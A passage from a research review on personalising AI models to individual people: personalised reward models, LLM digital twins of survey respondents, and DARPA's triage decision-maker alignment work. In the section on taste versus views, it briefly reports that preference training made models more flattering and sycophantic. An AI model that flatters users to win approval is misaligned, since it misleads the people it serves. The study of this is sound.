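Other work is more positive, but the gains are small. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) turns a user's past choices into a written persona. On PRISM and Chatbot Arena data, these personas clearly helped language models that judge answers from a prompt, but helped trained reward models only slightly. *P-GenRM* (2026) beat all the shared and personal reward models in its comparison, with a macro-averaged accuracy of 65.2%. A shared reward model in *PEBS* (2026) predicted 64.0% of the choices of PRISM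 users who weren't in its training data. The tests differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but neither is evidence of a large benefit from knowing the individual.

The best evidence comes from asking the same people again. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

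- an off-the-shelf Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained on everyone's PRISM choices
- the same model trained with a small set of learned numbers for each user
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt

| | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with off-the-shelf model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
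| Off-the-shelf | 22.0% | – |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training alone produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personal training added a statistically significant 1.5 points, but the models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversation. The poor result for descriptions may not apply to stronger models, since the largest model given one had 70 billion parameters. Models given descriptions also wrote shorter answers, which accounts for much of the poor result.

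People weren't very consistent either. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, even though they rated and ranked the models in the same sitting. GPT-4o, given the participant's profile and the same conversations, identified the top-ranked model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Steering with a personality questionnaire

Activation steering can personalise a model without any votes on answers. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) used questionnaires from about 307,000 volunteers, who rated how accurately statements about behaviour described them. For each person in the test, the researchers turned answers to a 120-question version into examples of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. They trained a simple probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between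 words, to tell the two kinds apart. They then pushed the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes in the directions those probes had found, searching for the best strength. The method stores about 1,000 numbers per person and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

The alignment score was the average distance between the model's answers and the person's on a 300-question version of the questionnaire, tested on 300 representative people. In 2024, a steered Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on this score, and steering took about a fifth as long as preference training. Both models are now long out of date, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. The longer questionnaire contains the shorter one, which makes the test easier unless the repeated questions are removed. A model that agrees with the same statements about itself as a person does may still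 make different decisions.

### Taste in answers or views about decisions?

If Tom votes for an answer that recommends giving the kidney to Patient B, he may agree with the recommendation or just like how the answer is written. His vote doesn't record which, so a reward model trained on it can't separate the two reasons.

Kirk and colleagues found that style strongly affected which answers participants preferred. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer raised the odds that a participant chose it by 57%. Participants also gave higher ratings to answers that flattered them or acted like a friend, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Training made the models do more of both. The advantage of the trained models was no larger for controversial topics than for open-ended chat, which is evidence against the idea that they had learned people's views. Reward models can learn the same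 preferences. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), a standard reward model's scores closely tracked length and, to a lesser extent, tone and sycophancy.

Length doesn't fully explain the ratings, though. Eldagla and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, always picking the answer with more words is right only 50.8% of the time. In PRISM-X, the personally trained model kept an advantage over the off-the-shelf one after adjusting for length, and the best predictor of a high rating was how specific the answer was. People's stated wishes also seem fairly stable. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

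But specificity is a quality of the answer, and those descriptions are about how an AI should behave. Neither shows what decision a person would want. Kirk and colleagues found that whether an answer took a clear position made no difference to its ratings, but they didn't measure which position it took. A better test would give people pairs of answers that match in length and tone but recommend different things, then check whether their votes predict the decisions they make themselves. Until someone runs such a test, we don't know how well accuracy on chat votes reflects accuracy on decisions.

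## Digital twins of survey respondents

Votes on chat answers don't separate what an answer recommends from how it is written. Most tests of digital twins avoid this problem by using survey questions, where people pick an option or a number. The first tests, in 2024 and early 2025, suggested that twins predict people's answers almost as well as people reproduce their own. A much larger test then found that twins barely distinguish one person from another. The two findings are compatible, and much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies scored the twins.

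### Twins built from interviews and questionnaires

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour voice interviews. An AI interviewer asked about their life stories and views on current issues, following a script sociologists had written for another project and improvising follow-up questions. The researchers put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

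Participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. The twins picked a participant's exact answer 68.9% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.3% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the first rate divided by the second, which treats participants' own consistency as the ceiling. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same measure.

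The interviews aren't public, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that anyone can use. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions, covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgment, and whether people would buy 40 products at various prices. A fourth session repeated the 88 questions on biases and purchases, and people reproduced their earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. Twins built from the rest of the data were 71.7% accurate, or 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

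### The mega-study

Both tests relied heavily on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

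GPT-4.1 acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions, using that person's answers to the 500 earlier questions. The three baselines were GPT-4.1 given only 14 demographic facts about the person, GPT-4.1 given no information about the person, and random answers generated without a model.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
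| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Correlation across people measures, for each question, how well the predictions track which participants gave higher or lower answers. The table shows the average over all outcomes. The model without personal data scored above zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question.

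Adding answers from two and a half hours of personal questions did not make the twins more accurate, by a statistically significant amount, than using the 14 demographic facts alone. The answers did improve the correlation, but only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the link between height and intelligence.

### Why accuracy flatters a prediction

For questions with numerical answers, both Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study define accuracy as:

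accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error) / (range of possible answers)

If Tom answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Suppose people's true answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model guesses 0.5 for everybody. Its errors range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25, so its accuracy is 0.75, even though it doesn't distinguish between people at all. If the answers cluster around the middle, the same guess scores even higher.

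In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) tested such a guess on the real data by predicting each person's answer to a question with the average of other people's answers to it. On 133 mega-study questions, this scored 76.9 out of 100, compared with 75.8 for the best version of the twins. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 93% of the retest ceiling, compared with 89% for the twins under the same scoring. The average has an advantage because it uses real people's answers to the question, which the twins never saw. But a score of about 88% isn't evidence that a twin has captured an individual.

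It may seem odd that twins with some information about the individual can lose to a guess that has none. The reason is that their predictions vary too much for how little they get right. Suppose the predictions have the right average, a correlation of r with people's answers, and a spread s times as wide as the spread of those answers. The mean squared error, as a multiple of the variance of people's answers, is:

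1 + s² − 2rs

Guessing the average for everyone means a spread of s = 0, which gives an error of 1. The mega-study twins had a typical spread of 0.63, according to Ahn and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.2, that gives an error of 1.14. The error would be lowest, at 0.96, if the spread equaled the correlation. So these twins could do better than guessing the average, but only if their predictions stayed much closer to it.

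Accuracy can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In an example adapted from Peng and colleagues, Miriam and Tom rate how little control they feel over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics predict 3 for both, while twins based on full data predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins based on full data correctly predict that Tom's rating is higher than Miriam's.

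### Why correlating across questions gives higher figures

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than the mega-study. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions. This rewards a model for recognising which questions get high answers from nearly everyone.

For instance, most people will agree strongly that they would return a lost wallet and disagree strongly that they would cheat a friend. A model that gives the average answer for everyone will therefore go up and down with Tom's answers, even though it has no information about Tom. If his departures from the average are unrelated to the averages themselves, the correlation will be:

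√(V_q / (V_q + V_p))

V_q is the variance of the average answers across questions, and V_p is the variance of the differences between Tom's answers and those averages. If they are equal, the correlation is 0.71. Correlating across people on a single question gives the same model no credit, because it predicts one answer for everyone.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found this gap in practice. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, correlations within a person were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and, for about half of the tasks, no higher than random answers could produce.

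### Are people just unpredictable?

If people's answers were mostly random, a low correlation might be the best anyone could do. Ahn and colleagues tested whether they were, using the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving each person's deviation from the average. About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable between sessions, and the rest was noise.

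A perfect predictor of the stable part would have a correlation of √0.61, or 0.78. The twins explained 5.3% of the variance, a correlation of 0.23, which left most of the predictable variance unexplained.

Of the 61 percentage points of stable variance, 55 came from differences specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The other 6 came from some people giving higher answers than others overall. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

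The twins did better when the personal data was relevant to the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, they recovered question-specific differences accounting for 13.4 percentage points of the variance. On 29 other questions, they recovered only 0.4 points, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. The participants had reported their party and political ideology, which presumably helped with the policy questions but not much with the others.

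The personal data may have contained too little about the new topics. To check, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same personal data and other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with 650 participants in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins had no answers to the new questions, so it is fairly impressive that they matched an XGBoost model trained on about 180 participants.

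### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five patterns in the twins' errors. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins' answers stay too close to those the model would give without personal data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from the model's answers without personal data and 0.252 from the real people's answers.

The twins were also stereotyped, since those given full personal data differed by only 0.132 from those given demographics alone. These distances somewhat exaggerate both problems, because people's answers contain noise and even an excellent twin might be closer to another model than to a person.

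Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, provide stronger evidence of stereotyping. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one real person's profile in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the real people's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for people with the same profile, but only at 0.28 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the model conformed to the profiles more than real people did. Running the model repeatedly didn't help much, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their profiles couldn't explain.

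The third distortion, representation bias, is that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. In the mega-study, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. An agent built this way would serve some people worse than others, and those people could not easily tell.

The twins' answers also leaned in particular directions, which Peng and colleagues call ideological bias. For example, twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, so a person who objects to it could have a twin that approves.

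The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins tend to show more knowledge and fewer biases than people do. In a new experiment, twins failed to reproduce people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment, probably because the model had learned the result in training. Testing twins on classic experiments can therefore overstate how closely they match human behavior.

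### Newer models and attempts at repair

Zhang and Ma repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, with no clear improvement on the original 71.7%. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects from the experiments on biased judgment. One of these effects is omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. In a scenario that tests for it, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but five of the models gave that answer between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

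They also tested whether personality scores mean the same thing for twins as for people. An extraversion score adds up answers to several questions, and comparing two groups' scores assumes metric invariance, which means that each question reflects extraversion equally strongly in both groups. Gemma 4's answers grouped into the usual five personality traits, but no model achieved metric invariance with people, and more than half of the questions reflected their trait to a different degree in twins than in people. The same score may therefore describe different personalities in a twin and a person.

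Newer models haven't necessarily done better on the mega-study either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output set to zero. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its predictions vary almost as much as real answers do. But Ahn and colleagues found that it also reduced the recovered question-specific variance from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, so the twins' answers were more realistically varied but matched individual participants less well. None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026.

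A more successful fix corrects the twins' predictions afterwards, without changing the twins. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) have each person's twin answer a new question along with many old ones. They fit a regression that predicts the twins' answers to the new question from their answers to the old ones, then apply it to the real people's old answers to predict how those people would answer the new question.

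Suppose twins who report being careful with money also tend to turn down a new subscription. If Tom's real answers show he is careful with money, the method will predict that he turns it down, even if his own twin would accept. The method only needs the relationships between the twins' answers to different questions to match those between real people's answers.

Fan and colleagues tested this on 13 ways of building twins from Twin-2K-500. The best correction improved the correlation across people for all 13, by 11% to 417%. Fine-tuned twins gained the most, rising from 0.058 to 0.299, the highest correlation of the 13. The test used the original Twin-2K-500 questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with the mega-study's 0.197.

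On film ratings, the method raised the correlation from 0.349 to 0.516, while putting the same ratings in the prompt raised it only to 0.406. This fits Arcanjo and colleagues' finding that simple statistics can beat prompting.

### The defenders' reply

In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and responded directly to the mega-study. Twins given only demographic data matched 60.4% of people's GSS answers. Interviews raised this to 69.4%, and interviews plus survey answers to 72.8%. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the combined data closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic-only twins and people's own consistency.

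Adding interviews and survey answers also reduced the distortions. Twins with only demographic data matched the generic model's answers 75% of the time and the real person's 61%. Twins with interviews and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data typically closed about half the gap between the demographic twins and real people.

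This is good evidence that twins can capture something individual. The results probably differ from the mega-study's in large part because the personal data here relate more closely to the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten GSS questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. The mega-study's personality tests and reasoning puzzles were less related to its new topics. The newer model seems to matter less, because accuracy from interviews alone was already 68.9% in 2024, on a slightly larger set of questions.

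Peng and colleagues had objected that nobody outside the project could check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. For the revision, the researchers screened every pairing of the two for overlap and removed 27 GSS questions. Three of the authors have founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards.

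Richer data didn't help with economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. The average error was 0.27 of the range with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average choice. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money. This exception is worrying for anyone who wants a twin to make decisions, because the games were the part of the study where choices had consequences.

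Defenders also propose uses that don't require a faithful copy of anyone. Anthis, Liu and colleagues argue in *Position* that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. The mega-study gives this some support. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as close to the truth as the average from 10 real people. The twins also tracked individual differences better on questions about personality, cognitive skills and people's interactions with technology, but worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable.

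In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the twins' effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with people's, though the twins' effects were typically about five times too large. Such results are weak evidence of how well twins predict individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that average effects on Twin-2K-500 can match even though the median correlation across people is 0.028.

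### Deciding for someone at a correlation of 0.2

A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for 4% of the variation between people. To see what this would mean for delegation, suppose a question splits people evenly between yes and no, and an agent chooses whichever side a person's twin predicts. If people's leanings and the twins' predictions follow a joint normal distribution (two related bell curves), the chance that the agent chooses as the person would is:

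1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At a correlation of 0.2, this is 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 55% for the mega-study's demographics-only twins. A correlation of 0.3, about the best that Fan and colleagues achieved on Twin-2K-500, gives 60%. A correlation of 0.78, the limit that Ahn and colleagues' data imply, would give 79%.

When most people agree, acting on the twin's prediction can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to share someone's data with a company, and 90% of people would agree to it. An agent that always agrees is right 90% of the time, but wrong for everyone who would refuse. If it instead refuses for the 10% of people predicted to be most opposed, then at a correlation of 0.2, only about 17% of that group would really have refused, and the agent's overall accuracy would fall to 83%.

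The 0.2 figure is an average, and twins predict answers to some questions far better. For the question about feeling a lack of control, the mega-study twins reached 0.555, which by the same formula means 69% accuracy when answers split evenly. But an agent can rely on such a figure only if someone has checked it against real people's answers to that kind of question. For repeated decisions, a record of the person's last choice is likely to help more than a longer profile, since people's own earlier answers captured nearly six times as much of what was distinctive about them as their twins did.

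## Medical triage: steering a model to a decision-maker's attributes

Measuring a few attributes of how someone decides, and giving the model only those, is simpler than building a digital twin from a long profile. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a research program, In the Moment, around this idea. DARPA now says the program investigates whether aligning AI to individual people affects willingness to delegate high-stakes decisions to it.

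DARPA announced the program in March 2022 and began with medical triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there isn't enough care for everyone. Experienced medics disagree about these decisions, so there is no set of correct answers for grading an algorithm. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) takes its solution from medical imaging, where experts may disagree about the exact edge of an organ. Researchers in that field accept an algorithm's outline if it falls within the range of experts' outlines. The program planned to compare an algorithm's decisions with the range of trusted medics' decisions in the same way.

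According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure the attributes of human decision-makers, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build algorithms to match those attributes, and CACI would run the evaluation. The University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses would work on ethics, law and policy. DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty events, but according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the second phase is about cybersecurity.

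### The triage dataset

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. The answer options are labeled by whether they show a high or low level of an attribute.

| Attribute | Scenarios | What someone high in it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Follows the rules even when an exception seems sensible |
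| Fairness | 6 | Ignores patients' identity, group and past actions |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Accepts a somewhat worse average outcome for less variation |
| Continuing care | 12 | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones |
| Moral desert | 12 | Favours patients with more moral merit |
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Tries to do the most good for the most people |

In one scenario, an ambulance has room for one patient. The medic has already loaded a wounded man when the police report that he is an armed robber, and that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition inside the store. Keeping the robber in the ambulance counts as high continuing care, and swapping him for the clerk counts as low. But a medic might also swap them because the clerk is more deserving of help, which is a matter of moral desert, so the choice alone doesn't show which attribute led to it.

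The researchers described one attribute in the model's prompt and told the model to be either high or low in it. The alignment score is how often the model chose the option with the right label, averaged over the six attributes.

### Weighted self-consistency

A model's answer can change from one run to the next. The usual remedy, called self-consistency, is to ask several times and take the most common answer. Hu and colleagues added a step in which they also ask the model to aim for the opposite target, and count those answers as votes against. The score of option c is:

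score(c) = n_target(c) − n_opposite(c)

Here n_target(c) is the number of times the model chose c in five answers to the target prompt, and n_opposite(c) is the same count for the opposite prompt. The method selects the option with the highest score.

Suppose the target is low continuing care, so the clerk is the right choice. The model chooses the robber three times and the clerk twice with the low prompt, and the robber all five times with the high prompt. Subtracting the high-prompt votes from the low-prompt votes gives the robber 3 − 5 = −2 and the clerk 2 − 0 = 2, so the method picks the clerk. A majority vote on the low prompt alone would have picked the robber.

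When there are only two options, the method picks the one that gets more votes under the target prompt than under the opposite prompt. This cancels out any bias the model shows under both prompts. The results fit this when Hu and colleagues varied the number of samples for Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Sampling five answers to the target prompt instead of one did not improve accuracy, but adding five answers to the opposite prompt raised it from 79.5% to 83.0% for high targets and from 75.8% to 86.4% for low ones. With one answer to each prompt, accuracy for high targets was only 66.3%, perhaps because the two answers were often the same and left a tie.

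The table shows the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2HL / (H + L), where H is accuracy for high targets and L is accuracy for low ones. A model that does well on only one kind of target gets a low harmonic mean.

| Model | Baseline | Prompt only | Weighted self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
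| Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |

The rise from 43.8 to 84.3 for Llama 2 13B slightly overstates the improvement. A baseline model gives the same answers whichever kind of target it is graded against, so its accuracies on the two kinds add up to 100% and their harmonic mean can't exceed 50. Guessing at random would get 50% on both, so 50 is a fairer starting point.

Falcon hardly improved. Hu and colleagues put the description of the attribute in the system message, and they speculate that Falcon handles system messages differently from the other models. Weighted self-consistency can only amplify a difference between the answers to the two prompts, so it can't help a model whose answers don't depend on the description.

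The dataset is also very small. Because overall accuracy weights every attribute equally, each of the three protocol-focus scenarios accounts for 5.6 percentage points of it, seven times as much as a utilitarianism scenario.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) introduced software for comparing models, prompts and attributes side by side. In its example, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The baseline model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. The same model treats the other person first when given a target of high moral desert, and cites their greater "moral merit".

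Ravichandran and colleagues also tested four newer models on the triage dataset, using only a prompt. Their average accuracy was between 66% and 75%, compared with about 50% for the baselines. Size didn't help much, since Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 74.1% and a Mistral model a tenth of that size scored 75.0%. The best result, 82.6%, came from Kaleido, a model that judges whether an action supports or opposes a given value. But Kaleido was right only 50% of the time on fairness, so a model with a good average can still do poorly on one attribute.

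### Why low and moderate targets are harder

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported frequent alignment errors in the original 62 scenarios, so it revised them and expanded the set to 200 human-checked scenarios. With no target, GPT-4o chose the high option in 85.5% of these. It chose the matching option 88% of the time when given a description of a high target, but only 22% of the time when given a low one, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

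One likely reason is that developers train models to be fair and careful, and many of the high options are what a well-behaved assistant would choose. The wording of the prompts probably contributes too. Hu and colleagues told the model to "strictly adhere" to the rules for high protocol focus, but only that it "may opt" to make exceptions for low protocol focus. A model can fully obey the second instruction and still follow every rule. Chen and colleagues used very similar wording.

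Chen and colleagues' own method, DecisionFlow, has the model list the relevant facts about each option and rate how much each fact matters given the target. It drops the facts with low ratings, adds up the rest and picks the option with the highest total. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on low targets to 68%, and its accuracy on high targets was 90.5%. An ordinary majority vote was 49.5% accurate on low targets. They didn't test weighted self-consistency, which might have done well because it cancels the model's default leaning.

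Moderate targets are difficult because words are vague about amounts. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) invented three people choosing an insurance plan: Alex, Brie and Chad, with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Weighted self-consistency matched their choices about 89% of the time overall with both GPT-4 and GPT-5. It was nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, which implies only about 70% accuracy for Brie. Mainali and colleagues found it hard to describe moderate risk tolerance without using words that also suggest one of the extremes.

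An older kind of program that looks up similar past cases did as well overall and better for Brie. It had 5,000 training cases and took the target as a number, so it didn't need a description. But Brie's "correct" choices are doubtful, because the original data had only high and low labels and the researchers trained a neural network to fill in the values between them.

### Scoring the options and letting code choose

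Another way to handle both problems is to let the model judge the options without making the choice. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, call their version few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute, the model gets a definition, a scoring scale and five similar scenarios whose options already have scores. It then writes out its reasoning and scores all the options in the new scenario together. Ordinary code rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks the option closest to the target by Euclidean distance:

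d(i) = √( Σ_k (s_ik − t_k)² )

Here s_ik is the score of option i on attribute k, and t_k is the target for that attribute.

Suppose Tom's target is 0.8 for moral desert and 0.2 for risk aversion. A medic can first treat either the thief or the person who stopped the thief. The thief will either recover completely or die, while the other person's recovery is fairly predictable.

| | Moral desert | Risk aversion | Distance from Tom's target |
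|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the other person first | 0.9 | 0.8 | √(0.1² + 0.6²) = 0.61 |
| Treat the thief first | 0.3 | 0.2 | √(0.5² + 0²) = 0.50 |

The code picks the thief, even though Tom generally favours patients with more moral merit. That may be the wrong choice for Tom, because the formula weights both attributes equally. If moral desert matters more to him and its squared difference counts double, the code picks the other person, whose distance is then 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the thief.

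A target describes where on the scale the chosen option should be, whereas the weights in the kidney example describe how much each attribute matters. If Tom doesn't care about moral merit, a target of 0 would be wrong because it favours options that go against merit, and a target of 0.5 would favour middling options. The attribute has to be left out of the target. Adams and colleagues suggest adding weights in future work, and Kitware reports that its newer cybersecurity system predicts how relevant each attribute is to a decision.

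People can inspect the method's scores and the reasoning behind them, and code can reuse the same scores for any number of targets without running the model again. But the first run is slower, because every attribute needs its own long prompt.

### Results on steerable benchmarks

In a steerable benchmark, the right answer depends on the target. Adams and colleagues made two by converting existing datasets. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies, which crowdworkers linked to six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In both benchmarks, the right answer is the one whose labels are closest to the target.

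The table shows average accuracy over a sample of targets, each of which included anywhere from one attribute to all of them. Choosing at random would give about 50%. The two models are versions of Llama with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| | Target described in prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus, 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus, 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
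| HelpSteer2, 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Regression with the smaller models and no repeated sampling scored 55% to 56% over all 117,649 possible targets for the Moral Integrity Corpus, slightly above chance. The 68.4% on HelpSteer2 is more impressive and shows that a stronger model can help a lot.

On the moral questions, though, a model more than 20 times the size scored less than one percentage point higher. The labels may be the reason, since each one combines the judgments of only three crowdworkers, and a value none of them mentioned gets a score of 0.5, as if the reply were neutral about it. Without a measure of how well people do on the same test, it's hard to know how much models could still improve.

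Regression did about equally well on high and low targets, while prompting again did poorly on low ones. Adding similar scenarios with the right answers to the prompt didn't help, so the benefit of regression doesn't come just from having examples. With regression, a formula makes the final choice, which removes one opportunity for the model's own leanings to affect the result.

However, some low targets are strange things to want. The lowest target on HelpSteer2 calls for an answer that is unhelpful, incorrect and incoherent, as well as simple and short. Being unable to steer a model to that target doesn't harm any real user, so it would be better to test targets that real people have.

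*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated slide deck by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the In the Moment evaluation team, describes four later attributes: merit focus, favouring one's own unit, protecting one's own safety, and searching for more patients instead of staying with current ones. Aligned models matched the target significantly better than baseline models on each attribute. They also did so when the targets combined all four attributes, using actual participants' scores.

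Controlling several attributes at once remains difficult for other methods. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that existing activation-steering methods raise all values about equally instead of mainly the intended one. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) finds that when a target combines several values, a strong one tends to dominate the others.

### What obvious labels can measure

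Whoever wrote each scenario in the original triage dataset also assigned its labels, and at least one other researcher reviewed them. Hu and colleagues designed the labels to be obvious to anyone who understood the definitions. Such labels make sense for testing whether a model can follow a description of an attribute, but they don't show that the attribute describes how any real medic decides.

Even the obvious labels can be debatable. In one scenario, a medic can split up six patients, treating three well and leaving three to an inexperienced colleague, or treat all six together and give each a moderate chance. The dataset labels the split as high risk aversion. Suppose the chances of survival are 90% and 10% with the split and 50% for everyone without it. Either way, three patients survive on average, but if the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of that number is 0.7 with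 the split and 1.2 without it. So the label is right if risk means variation in the total number of survivors. But someone who thinks about individual patients could reasonably see the split as the bigger gamble, because it leaves three of them with only a 10% chance.

It is even harder to agree on labels when the cases are realistic. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, had eight physicians judge whether the options in 50 clinical dilemmas promoted or violated four values, including patient autonomy and avoiding harm. On average, two physicians agreed on only 59% of the labels. Most disagreements were about whether a value was relevant, and few physicians gave opposite labels.

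Measuring an individual's priorities is difficult too. Chandak and colleagues asked 25 physicians to choose an option in each of the 50 dilemmas, then used a form of the logit rule to estimate how much weight each physician gave to the four values. They could statistically rule out equal weights for only 11 of the 25. The other 14 may well have weighted the values unequally, but 50 choices weren't enough to show it.

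A model can therefore score high on a triage benchmark and agree with a person much less often. Suppose Tom chooses the option with high moral desert in 70% of real cases, and an aligned model chooses it in 84%. If his exceptions and the model's are unrelated, they will agree in 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 64% of cases. Even a model that always chose the high option would agree with him only 70% of the time. To do better, a model would have to predict when Tom makes exceptions, and a single score for moral desert doesn't contain that information. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't link their results to any real outcome, and that it is unclear whether attributes like these can easily be inferred for different users.

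### One clinician's choices

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used Kohane's own clinical judgments as the target instead of attributes. For each of 200 pairs of invented patients, Kohane chose which one a primary care doctor should see first. Three models then judged the same pairs, with and without 100 other examples of Kohane's decisions. The table shows their agreement with Kohane as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

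| | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Easy pairs only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Hard pairs only | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| With 100 examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

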